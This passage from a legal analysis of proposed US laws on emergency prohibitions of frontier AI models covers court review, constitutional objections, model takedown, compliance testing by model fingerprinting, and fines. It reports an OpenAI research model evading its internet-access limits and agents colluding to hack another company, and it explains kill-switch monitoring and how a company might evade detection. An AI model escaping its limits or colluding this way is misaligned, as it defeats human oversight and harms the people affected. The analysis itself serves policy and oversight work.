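The bill has no court procedure of its own, but the developer could still have sued under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets people challenge a federal agency's final action unless Congress has provided otherwise. The prohibition would have been final once the Under Secretary issued it. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a company suing under the 1946 Act need not first use an optional appeal within the agency. However, a developer that asked the agency for another review might have had to wait for the result before suing, because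 courts usually treat a decision as not final while the same party is asking the agency to change it.

So the developer could have sued within days, probably in its home district, and asked the judge to pause the prohibition under the ordinary test. The judge would have applied the same "arbitrary and capricious" standard as under the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have had easier access to the courts under this bill, which has no rules on judicial review, than under the FRONTIER Act, which has a page of them. But a developer that lost would have remained under a prohibition with no expiry date.

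A newer House bill would instead let developers go ahead when the government is late. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require the National Security Agency to review covered models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. That protects developers from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through.

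### Acting before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and a hearing. A developer could object that section 8 stops its business weeks before it gets a hearing.

The general test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the government end a man's disability benefits before a full hearing. Courts weigh three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of that procedure. The private interest here is large, since a developer whose model earns $20 million a day would lose $760 million in 38 days. The risk of a mistake is also considerable, because the evidence is new and experts disagree about it. But the government's interest is in preventing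 the possible deaths of more than 50 people, and courts give that kind of interest great weight.

Older cases favour the government even more clearly. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), officials had seized shipments of a harmless food supplement because they thought its labelling was misleading. The Supreme Court held that the company had no right to a hearing before the seizures, and that it couldn't sue separately to challenge the officials' initial finding. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt a mine immediately if it threatened public safety or significant environmental harm.

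But both companies had better access to review than an AI developer would have. Each seizure in *Ewing* began a court case in which the owner could contest the charge. In *Hodel*, the government had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the Court relied partly on the availability of judicial review. Section 8 allows 14 days for a rescission request and up to 40 for a hearing decision, and the developer mostly cannot go to court in the meantime.

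The government's best answer is probably *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). After a grand jury indicted a bank president, regulators suspended him under a law that allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision. The Court accepted the delay, partly because the indictment showed that the suspension wasn't baseless. Under the FRONTIER Act, a referral from a licensed outside evaluator could provide similar reassurance. Without one, the Secretary's preliminary judgment would be the only basis for the shutdown.

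The power to issue an order before a hearing would very likely survive a court challenge. The bar on court review is more vulnerable, especially if a Secretary imposed a 45-day shutdown on weak evidence and then let the order lapse. Congress could remove much of the doubt by letting a judge hear an emergency application within, say, a week.

### Software and model output as speech

The First Amendment objection has two versions. One is that the model itself is speech, because it is software. The other is that its answers are speech, which users have a right to receive.

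In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that his code was protected expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, but said that the government may regulate what code does under a less demanding test.

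These cases give AI developers only limited support. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights to learn what its developer thinks. Publishing weights does let researchers study the model, which gives developers some basis for arguing that it is speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

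The version about answers seems stronger, since answers are plainly words that people read. The case law is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling didn't bind other courts.

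If a court treated the answers as speech, the reason for the order would matter a lot. An order based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help is about conduct. The closest precedent is probably *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), in which the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and still upheld the law. That law would cut off a platform with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Court accepted that it was about foreign access to users' data, not the content of their videos. Judges would have more reason to be sceptical of an AI order, because it would rest on one official's decision rather than a judgment by Congress about a foreign adversary.

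An order based on what a model tells people about making weapons looks like a restriction on content, which can be lawful. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist organisations, even for peaceful purposes. But an order that blocked every answer to prevent a few dangerous ones would be hard to defend if a filter could block those few. Section 8 lets the Secretary restrict particular uses or require safeguards, so the developer could ask why the Secretary hadn't done that.

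The bar on court review also raises a First Amendment problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must promptly go to court or let the film be shown. The government would reply that *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) limited that rule to schemes that judge content, and that an order about dangerous capabilities doesn't judge content. That reply is convincing for a model that can carry out cyberattacks but much less so for one that can give instructions for making a nerve agent, although few judges would want to allow those instructions back online.

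### Whether the government owes compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Section 8 has no clause on compensation, even for an order that a court later finds unlawful.

Courts would probably decide whether an order is a taking, which requires compensation, under the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). That test considers the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. A temporary restriction to protect public safety usually isn't a taking under it. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government couldn't take part of a farmer's raisin crop without paying, but that case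 involved a physical seizure, and a developer under an order keeps its weights.

The developer's best response is that models lose value much faster than land. After three renewals, a model could have been offline for about a year and competitors might have overtaken it, so a temporary order could destroy most of its value. But the Supreme Court observed in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that people who own goods for commercial use should expect that new regulation might make them worthless. AI companies whose own executives warn of catastrophe would struggle to argue that they didn't expect regulation.

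Even a successful takings claim would only win the owner money, usually in the Court of Federal Claims, a separate court in Washington that hears money claims against the government. Courts don't normally block government action as a taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards, so this objection wouldn't put the model back online.

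## Taking the model down and finding out whether it is still in use

A developer can usually stop offering a model to the public within minutes or hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Tracking down all the other copies can take weeks, and is impossible if the weights are public. The government also has to find out whether the developer has complied, but neither main bill sets up inspections for that purpose.

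### Switching off each channel

Each API request names a model, and a routing program passes the request to a server where that model's weights are loaded. To withdraw the model, the developer sets the router to reject requests that use its name and then unloads the weights. It can leave customers' accounts open, since they may need them for other models. It also has to check for less obvious routes to the model, such as a general name like "latest", or versions that customers have fine-tuned on the developer's service.

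Stopping a model inside the company can be slower. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff were confused about whether the run was meant to stop, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

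OpenAI announced a faster system, Control Room, in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an ID and that, before producing output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once someone orders a job stopped, output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

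The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the instruction, so they don't include the time people spend deciding. A company that might receive a prohibition order should settle in advance who can give that instruction. Control Room also stops jobs rather than whole models, so staff would presumably need a list of every job that uses the prohibited model. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models it serves to customers.

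Cutting off a model's output stops an AI agent from choosing its next step, but a script the agent has already started may keep running. Staff therefore have to cancel the agent's passwords and check what it left behind, so they need to know where it was working. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

The times in this table are rough estimates, apart from the 35 seconds.

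| Channel | What the developer does | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Its own API and apps | Refuses requests for the model and unloads the weights | Minutes to hours |
| Cloud partners | Tells each partner to remove the model from all its data centres | Hours to days |
| Copies on customers' computers | Ends the licence and asks for written confirmation of deletion | Days to weeks |
| Internal agents | Stops the jobs, cancels passwords and looks for leftover programs | 35 seconds per job with a system like OpenAI's; days for the checks |
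| Stored weights | Finds all copies, including backups, and restricts access to them | Weeks |
| Published weights | Deletes the official download | Minutes, but other people's copies remain |

The developer may be unable to shut the model down itself in a cloud partner's data centres. It should forward the order to the partner immediately, partly because the FRONTIER Act binds a partner only once the partner knows about it. If a customer runs the model on computers with no internet connection, the developer can't switch it off remotely or see whether the customer has deleted it.

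Securing the weights is usually the slowest job. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI immediately paused some of its research use of frontier models. But raising the security standard of its research systems took substantial engineering work and delayed research.

An order under the FRONTIER Act must include a timeline for compliance, and the Secretary could sensibly set a different deadline for each channel. A developer might have an hour to close its API, two days to get confirmation from cloud partners and three weeks to deliver a signed list of all known copies. Commerce's 90-minute deadline in June would be far too short for compiling that list. The order also shouldn't require the developer to delete every copy, because engineers need one to work on a repair and investigators need one for comparison.

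### Weights that people have already downloaded

An open-weight model can run without contacting its developer, so anyone who has the files can use them offline, rename them and pass them on. The licence may not help the developer recall the files. Many developers use Apache 2.0, which gives users irrevocable permission to copy and distribute the work.

An order can still make the developer stop hosting the files, publishing updates and selling access to the model. This has some value because the largest open-weight models need several expensive chips to run, so many people use them through a commercial service. Closing the developer's service would inconvenience casual users until they found another host, but it wouldn't stop a government or a well-funded criminal group with its own hardware.

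Stopping updates could also do harm. If the developer makes the model safer, people who have the old version should be able to get the new one. The FRONTIER Act allows partial restrictions, so the Secretary could exempt such updates.

### Logs, signed statements and cloud records

The easiest way to check compliance is to ask for the developer's logs, which typically record the time, account and model name for each request. Entries for the prohibited model should stop soon after the order. But the developer chooses the names and could run the same weights under a new one, so an inspector should also compare the hashes of the files on the servers with the hash of the prohibited model, and ask what the chips that ran it are now used for.

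Even an honest company's logs may be incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently hadn't known that its agents had built a message board and worked together to hack another company. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". A company with similar gaps could hand over every log it had, and a running copy of the model might not appear in any of them.

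The government could also ask an executive to sign a statement that the model is off. The statement proves little by itself, but knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison (18 U.S.C. 1001). An executive who has to sign personally will probably ask the engineers harder questions. Some chips can produce a signed record of the software they have loaded. This can show that one server is running a permitted model, but the prohibited model could still be running on another server.

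Cloud companies' records are useful because the developer doesn't control them. They can show who rented the chips, for how long and how much data went in and out, though usually not which model was running. The 2024 bill from the U.S. Senate would have made cloud companies record the name, internet address, location and ultimate owner of each foreign customer. That would help investigators trace a foreign company that rented American servers to run a prohibited model, but the requirement didn't cover American customers.

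The Senate bill would also have required owners of very large data centres to report the centres' locations. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, which takes tens of thousands of AI chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so someone could run a prohibited model in a data centre too small to fall under the requirement.

### Testing which model a service is running

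Investigators can also test a service without its operator's cooperation by sending it questions and comparing its answers with those of the prohibited model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers vary, but the overall pattern is fairly stable. Suppose investigators ask each model for a random animal 100 times. The prohibited model answers "otter" 40 times, the suspicious service 38 times, and other models hardly ever. A match on one question is weak evidence, but matches on dozens of questions can build a strong case.

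*Model Equality Testing* (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from two sources and measures how different the two sets are, then calculates how often a difference that large would arise by chance if both sources were running the same model. If it would arise less than 5% of the time, the tester concludes that the sources are running different models or different versions of one model.

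A simple version of the test had a median power of 77.4% with an average of ten answers per prompt, so it typically caught an altered model about three times in four. The researchers tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published.

Fingerprinting uses a small set of questions chosen because different models answer them differently. A program trained on many models' answers then picks the closest match. In 2024 Pasquini and colleagues reported that their tool, LLMmap, could distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using as few as eight questions.

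*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used both methods on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. The equality tests covered three services and eight model configurations, using questions from four benchmarks. The models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from OpenAI's official versions on mathematics and science questions, and the fingerprinting results supported this finding.

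A shadow API may sell a cheap model under a famous name, but a company defying an order would sell the prohibited model under a different name. The regulator would have to prove that the model being sold is the prohibited one, and an equality test can only provide evidence that two models differ. A test that finds no difference may have used too few answers. Even if it finds a difference, the service may be running a slightly modified version of the prohibited model, which a FRONTIER Act order would normally cover.

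Provenance testing, which looks for signs that one model derives from another, fits the regulator's problem better. In 2025, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena proposed a method that tests whether a suspected copy agrees with the original more often than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 models, it found 80–90% of the derived models, and when it identified a model as derived, it was right 90–95% of the time. But the largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have, so the error rates for frontier models might be quite different.

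False alarms would be a serious problem if a regulator tested the whole market. Suppose 10 of 1,000 services secretly run the prohibited model, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag nine services that run the model and about ten that don't, so a flagged service would have only about an even chance of running it. The test would still be useful, because investigators could look closely at about 19 services instead of 1,000.

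All these methods work less well when a service changes the model's answers or uses several models at once. Many companies do both for ordinary commercial reasons. A model trained on the prohibited model's answers may also resemble it closely, even if its developer never had the weights and finished training before the order. Outside tests can't detect purely internal use, because investigators can't send questions to the model.

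The tests also need answers from the original model for comparison. Investigators can't collect these from the official service once it has closed, so they should collect several thousand before the shutdown or arrange for the developer to keep a copy of the model available for testing. Section 8 allows this testing, since giving a third party access mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

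### What a test result would prove in court

A judge would first have to decide whether a jury should hear about the test. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges consider whether other people have tested and reviewed a scientific method, what its error rate is, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. Tests of model identity have published error rates, but the defence would certainly point out that these are mostly for small models that nobody was trying to disguise.

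If the judge allowed it, a good result could show that a service's answers on certain dates were much closer to the prohibited model's than to those of any other model in the comparison. That might be enough in a civil case with some supporting evidence, but it would be a weak basis for a criminal conviction.

The result wouldn't show who was running the model, how they got it or whether they knew about the order. It also wouldn't show what happened on days when nobody tested the service, which matters because the FRONTIER Act treats each day as a separate violation. No test can certify that a service is clean, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a passed equality test covers only the answers that the testers sampled.

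More realistically, investigators could use a match to help get a search warrant. If they then found a file on the server with the same hash as the prohibited model, they could prove which model it was without relying on statistics.

### What officials may inspect under each bill

Section 8 of the U.S. House bill gives the Secretary of Commerce no power to enter a data centre, demand records or issue a subpoena to check whether a developer is obeying an order. Other parts of the bill provide some access through private firms.

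Large developers must let their annual auditor see the relevant records, staff and systems. But the audit covers the company's own safety plan, not its compliance with an order, and the developer may forbid the auditor from taking notes or making copies. If the developer redacts the published report, it must send the Under Secretary a full copy, but the Attorney General and state attorneys general are entitled only to the redacted version.

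The licensed evaluators that the very largest developers must retain are more useful. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to monitor "significant changes in risk", and a suspected breach of an emergency order would arguably qualify. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can also see the evaluator's full report and supporting materials. A developer that refuses the evaluator access faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But no developer has to retain an evaluator until at least a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first suitable one.

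The Secretary could get further access by writing conditions into the order. For example, the order could allow the developer to use the model for repair work only while an outside evaluator has live access to the logs. Such conditions wouldn't help much against a developer that didn't want an exemption and was willing to lie.

The 2024 Senate bill would have required a developer to give the Under Secretary any additional materials needed for the pre-release review. That power would have ended with the review, so the Under Secretary couldn't have used it to check whether the developer later obeyed a prohibition. The bill also allowed for procedures to verify developers' cybersecurity, which might have shown who could copy the weights. It contained no power to inspect premises or issue subpoenas.

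Both bills would create crimes, so ordinary criminal investigators could investigate violations. A grand jury can subpoena records, and a judge can issue a search warrant if there is probable cause. In a civil case, the Attorney General can demand documents from the other side. These powers are strong, but investigators need a reason to suspect someone before using them. Routine inspections would be valuable because they can find a breach that nobody suspects.

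### Employees who report a breach

If a company secretly keeps a prohibited model running for its own research, an employee may be the only person who can tell the government. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection, though the Great American AI Act, an earlier and longer discussion draft, included it.

The FRONTIER Act creates a confidential channel for the public to report "critical safety incidents", which include stolen weights, loss of control of a model and actual catastrophic harm. Breaking an emergency order isn't on the list, so the channel may not cover an employee who reports that a suspended model is still running. The Under Secretary must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

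Existing law gives some protection to employees who report a breach. Under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), it is a crime to retaliate against someone, including by interfering with their job, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. A wilful breach of an emergency order would be a federal offence, so an employee who reported one to the FBI would probably be covered, but one who reported it only to the new AI office in the Commerce Department might not be. The statute also doesn't give a dismissed employee a clear way to sue for their job back.

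Lau and colleagues say Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting. That could bring breaches of an order into the confidential channel. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the revision's full text was still unpublished on 29 November. A clause that let employees report a breach to either Commerce or the FBI, and sue if their employer punished them for it, would cost the government far less than a staff of inspectors.

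## Injunctions and daily fines

Once investigators find that a developer is still running a prohibited model, the government would normally bring a civil suit before considering prosecution. A criminal trial takes months to prepare, but within a day or so a judge can order a company to switch a model off. The government can also seek a fine for each day the developer keeps running the model. The fines in the bills are small compared with the revenue of a company like Anthropic, so the court order is probably more effective.

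### Getting a court order

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge normally grants one only if the request meets the four conditions the Supreme Court listed in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The person asking must face irreparable harm, money must be inadequate to compensate for it, and the injunction must be fair to both sides and consistent with the public interest.

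The FRONTIER Act drops much of this test. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Attorney General can sue in the federal district court in Washington to enforce an emergency order, collect a penalty, or both. If the Attorney General shows that someone has violated the order or is about to, the court "shall issue" an injunction or another order requiring compliance. The government doesn't have to prove that the harm would be irreparable or that a fine would be inadequate.

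The words "about to violate" matter most for open-weight models, because an injunction would achieve little once the weights are published. If a developer announces that it will publish a prohibited model's weights on Friday, the Attorney General can go to court before then.

A judge might still find some discretion in this clause. A 1942 price-control law used very similar wording, and the Supreme Court held in *Hecht v. Bowles* (1944) that it didn't require judges to issue an injunction for every breach. The defendant was a department store that had overcharged customers by mistake and had already corrected its prices. The FRONTIER Act leaves judges less room, because any alternative to an injunction must also require compliance. A judge could probably adjust the deadlines but not let the model stay online on the grounds that hospitals had come to rely on it.

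The clause also covers provisional orders, which courts mostly can't review. A judge who thought the evidence for such an order was weak would still have to order compliance, unless the developer had a constitutional claim.

The 2024 U.S. Senate bill only lets the Attorney General seek "appropriate relief" in federal district court. It doesn't mention irreparable harm, so a judge would probably apply the ordinary test for an injunction. The government would then have to persuade the judge that keeping the model online would cause serious harm, which is almost the same as defending the Under Secretary's finding again. The government would often succeed, since a model that helps people build biological weapons threatens harm that money can't repair. But the developer could dispute the danger, which the FRONTIER Act wouldn't allow at this stage.

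### Contempt of court

A prohibition order is already binding, but a government can also ask a judge to repeat it as an injunction. Disobeying the injunction is contempt of court, which judges can punish much faster than a government department can collect a fine.

Civil contempt is meant to make someone obey a court order. The judge can set a fine that grows every day, or jail an executive who has the power to switch the model off and refuses. Either sanction ends when the company or executive obeys. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, so the accused has most of the protections of a criminal trial, including a jury if the penalty is serious.

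Civil contempt fines have no fixed maximum. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the harm that continued disobedience would cause, the defendant's wealth, and how large a fine would make the defendant obey. A judge could therefore set a much larger fine for Anthropic than for a start-up.

The fines can also rise quickly. In 1988 a federal judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, for refusing to carry out a housing desegregation plan it had agreed to. The fine started at $100 and doubled every day. The city council gave in when the fine was approaching $1 million a day. A fine that started at $1 million and doubled daily would reach $256 million on the ninth day, more than Anthropic earns in a day.

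In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges shouldn't use civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order covered the conduct. There might be such doubt if a developer released a new model trained partly on the prohibited model's answers. The government would then have to ask the judge to name the new model in the injunction.

The other limit is that a fine may require a jury trial, depending on how the judge words it. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had announced fixed fines for each future breach of an injunction during a strike. The fines came to more than $64 million, of which $52 million was still in dispute when the case reached the Supreme Court. The Court held that these fines were criminal, so the union should have had a jury trial. A daily fine that stops once the company switches the model off is much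 less likely to require one, because the company can end the fine at any time by complying.

### How much the daily fines would hurt

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $185 million a day. The table compares this with the maximum fines in three bills.

The last column is more useful because a developer that obeys an order loses only the prohibited model's revenue. Its figures are based on the assumption that the model earns a tenth of total revenue, or $18.5 million a day.

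| Maximum daily fine | Share of all revenue | Share of the model's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1m (2024 Senate bill) | 0.5% | 5% |
| $10m (FRONTIER Act, one violation) | 5% | 54% |
| $20m (AI Kill Switch Act) | 11% | 108% |

On these figures, only the $20 million daily fine exceeds what the model earns in a day. The Senate bill's fine would be a minor running cost. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied an order for 30 days would earn $555 million from the model and pay at most $300 million in fines.

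Revenue overstates the benefit of defiance, though. Suppose the model costs $7.5 million a day to run, which leaves $11 million of its daily revenue. If the developer obeyed the order, some customers would switch to its other models, and it might keep half of that $11 million. Defying the order would then gain the developer only $5.5 million a day, so a daily fine of $10 million would make defiance unprofitable.

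But the calculation changes if the prohibited model is the company's best one. Customers might move all their business to a competitor. A model that staff use internally may earn no revenue and still be worth more than $10 million a day to the company if it speeds up work on the next model. Secret internal use is also hard to detect. If the company thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught, it would expect a $10 million fine to cost only $2.5 million on average.

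Fixed sums also go out of date quickly in this industry. In October 2025 Biometric Update described the minimum fine of $1 million a day in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That was more plausible then, because Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, which made $1 million almost 7% of a day's revenue. A year later it was 0.5%. Federal agencies adjust most civil penalties for inflation every year, but those adjustments are far too small to match a twelvefold increase in revenue.

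California's lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### What counts as one violation

The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is $10 million "per violation", and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. The bill doesn't define a violation. If a developer keeps a prohibited model available through its API, its own app and two cloud companies, a court could count one violation a day or four, so the maximum daily fine could be $10 million or $40 million. If every business customer counted separately, a developer with 1,000 of them would face up to $10 billion a day.

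The developer would argue that the bill's rule about days shows that Congress meant to count violations by the day. The government could answer that the rule only covers violations that last, and that several can run at once. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office gives the government's reading some support, because it describes the bill's penalty for breaking the reporting rules, which has the same wording, as up to $1 million "per violation per day".

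Courts have accepted very high counts of violations. In *United States v. Reader's Digest* (1981), a publisher had broken a Federal Trade Commission order by mailing promotional material that looked like cheques. A federal appeals court counted each of about 18 million mailings as a violation, but upheld a penalty of only $1.75 million, about ten cents each. A judge would probably treat an AI developer similarly, using the count to raise the maximum penalty and then choosing a sum that seemed reasonable. The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines might also limit the total.

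The FRONTIER Act's penalty applies separately to each person the order binds, so a developer and two cloud companies that knowingly helped it could together owe up to $30 million a day.

Published weights create the opposite problem, because the count of violations may be too low. A developer that posts a prohibited model's weights and deletes the file the same day may have committed only one violation, with a maximum penalty of $10 million, even if thousands of people already have copies. The government could argue that the violation continues as long as the copies circulate, but the developer would no longer be doing anything the order forbids.

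The fine in the Senate bill is harder to multiply, because the bill sets it at up to $1 million "per day to a person" who fails to comply. The government might argue for a separate fine for each provision the person broke, but a developer that kept one prohibited model online through four channels would still be breaking only one provision.

Congress could settle most of this by defining each day of deployment on each channel as a separate violation. The Secretary could also list each channel as a separate restriction in the order, which would make it easier to argue that each breach counts separately.

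### Fines that rise with revenue

Anthropic's June framework proposes civil penalties that increase with repeated violations and with a company's global annual revenue, but it gives no percentages. These penalties would apply to developers that fail to test their models, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The framework also lists fines for deploying models with inadequately mitigated risks, but doesn't specify how to calculate those fines.

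At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would have revenue of $68 billion a year. A penalty of 1% of that would be $680 million, equal to 68 days of fines at the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day for one violation. A developer with annual revenue of $100 million would owe only $1 million under the same 1% penalty. Under the Act's fixed maximum, it could owe $10 million for a single day, more than a month of its revenue, although a judge could choose a lower figure.

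Scaling fines by revenue has drawbacks too. Google would pay far more than Anthropic for the same breach because of its advertising business, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would pay nothing. A law could deal with the second problem by setting the maximum fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of revenue, whichever is higher, as the EU's AI Act does for most companies.

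A daily penalty tied to the prohibited model's revenue would be better suited to a continuing breach. If the maximum were twice what the model earned that day, a company of any size would usually lose money by continuing to deploy it. Investigators would need the company's accounts to calculate the penalty, and internal use would need a separate fixed sum.

### Whether an agency can impose the fines without a jury

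The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own hearings. The Court reasoned that these penalties are meant to punish, that defendants facing such penalties could historically have a jury, and that securities fraud closely resembled common-law fraud.

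The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because the Attorney General has to sue for the penalty. The company could ask for a jury to decide whether it had broken the order, and the judge could then set the amount, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Tull v. United States* (1987). The jury wouldn't decide whether the model was dangerous, because the bill bars courts from re-examining a final order in an enforcement case. That bar is probably constitutional, since the penalty is for disobeying the order and the jury would still decide whether the company did so. A company has no right to a jury on the injunction itself.

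The Senate bill is more vulnerable because it provides that the Under Secretary "shall issue a fine" and describes no hearing, court case or jury trial, even though its sponsors introduced it six months after *Jarkesy*. Homeland Security would also charge fines directly under the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That could raise the same problem.

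The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the rule on 4 June in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026) explains the procedure. The FCC sends the company a notice with a proposed penalty, considers its written response and then issues an order. The company can pay and appeal, or do nothing and wait for the government to sue.

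The Court upheld this system by eight votes to one because the FCC's order doesn't oblige anyone to pay. If the Justice Department sues, the trial starts afresh, "as if the Commission never found any facts at all" (the Court, quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) adds that an unpaid fine accrues no interest and that the FCC can't hold it against the company in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties immediately, for example by garnishing wages.

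A court could uphold the Senate bill's fines by reading them the same way. The bill gives the Under Secretary no way to collect a fine, so the Attorney General could sue for the money and prove the case to a jury. However, the bill doesn't guarantee a fresh trial or stop the Commerce Department from counting an unpaid fine against a developer in its next review. If the department could deduct the fine from the developer's tax refund, the scheme would look much more like the SEC's.

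The government could also argue that no jury is needed because the offence is new. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency impose penalties for breaking workplace safety rules that had no close equivalent in the common law. Deploying a prohibited AI model has no obvious equivalent either. But the Court warned in *Jarkesy* that judges should apply this exception with care, so Congress would be unwise to rely on it. Commerce's existing power to fine exporters is probably safer, because the Court has long accepted decisions without a jury in matters of foreign commerce.

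If courts upheld the Senate bill's fines only because nobody had to pay them before a trial, the fines would put less pressure on a defiant developer. Broadband Breakfast's *Companies Might Consider Nonpayment After Supreme Court Upheld FCC Fine Powers* (2026) quotes Blair Levin, an analyst and former FCC chief of staff, who expects that companies can now ignore the FCC's fines and risk a lawsuit. The Justice Department has five years to sue over an FCC fine, and a frontier model may be obsolete long before that deadline.

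Both bills would also leave the decision to sue to the Justice Department. State attorneys general can opt in to enforce the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, but section 8 gives them no such role for emergency orders. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured company could leave the Secretary's order in place without enforcing it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can let an agency bring its own lawsuits. Giving the Commerce Department that power would remove one possible obstacle, though the Secretary and the Attorney General answer to the same President.

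## What a prosecutor must prove: knowing and wilful deployment

In the two main bills, the prison terms depend on what people at the company knew, but the daily fines mostly don't. The 2024 Senate bill punishes people who acted "knowingly", and the FRONTIER Act punishes those who acted "willfully". Courts have disagreed for decades about what a prosecutor must prove to meet each standard.

### The wording of the two offences

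Section 9(c) of the U.S. Senate bill applies to anyone who "knowingly deployed a covered frontier artificial intelligence model in violation of subsection (a)". Subsection (a) forbids deploying a model "that has been prohibited from deployment by the Under Secretary".

Section 8(m)(3) of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to a person who "willfully violates, or willfully directs, induces, or procures a violation of, an emergency order". Both offences carry up to ten years in prison, and the FRONTIER Act also allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

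Lawyers divide an offence into elements, and the accused goes free if the jury has a reasonable doubt about any of them.

| Element | 2024 Senate bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A person | An individual or entity, but only a frontier developer can "deploy" | Anyone the order binds; apparently anyone at all for directing, inducing or procuring a violation |
| An act | Deploying the model | Whatever the order forbids, which may include development or internal use |
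| A covered model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, accessible to US users, and either general-purpose or designed for a listed field such as biology | A model the order names, or one that someone modified or derived from it |
| A prohibition in force | The Under Secretary's decision after a review, with notice to the developer within five days | An order that the Secretary has served and that hasn't lapsed or ended in some other way |
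| A state of mind | Knowingly | Wilfully |

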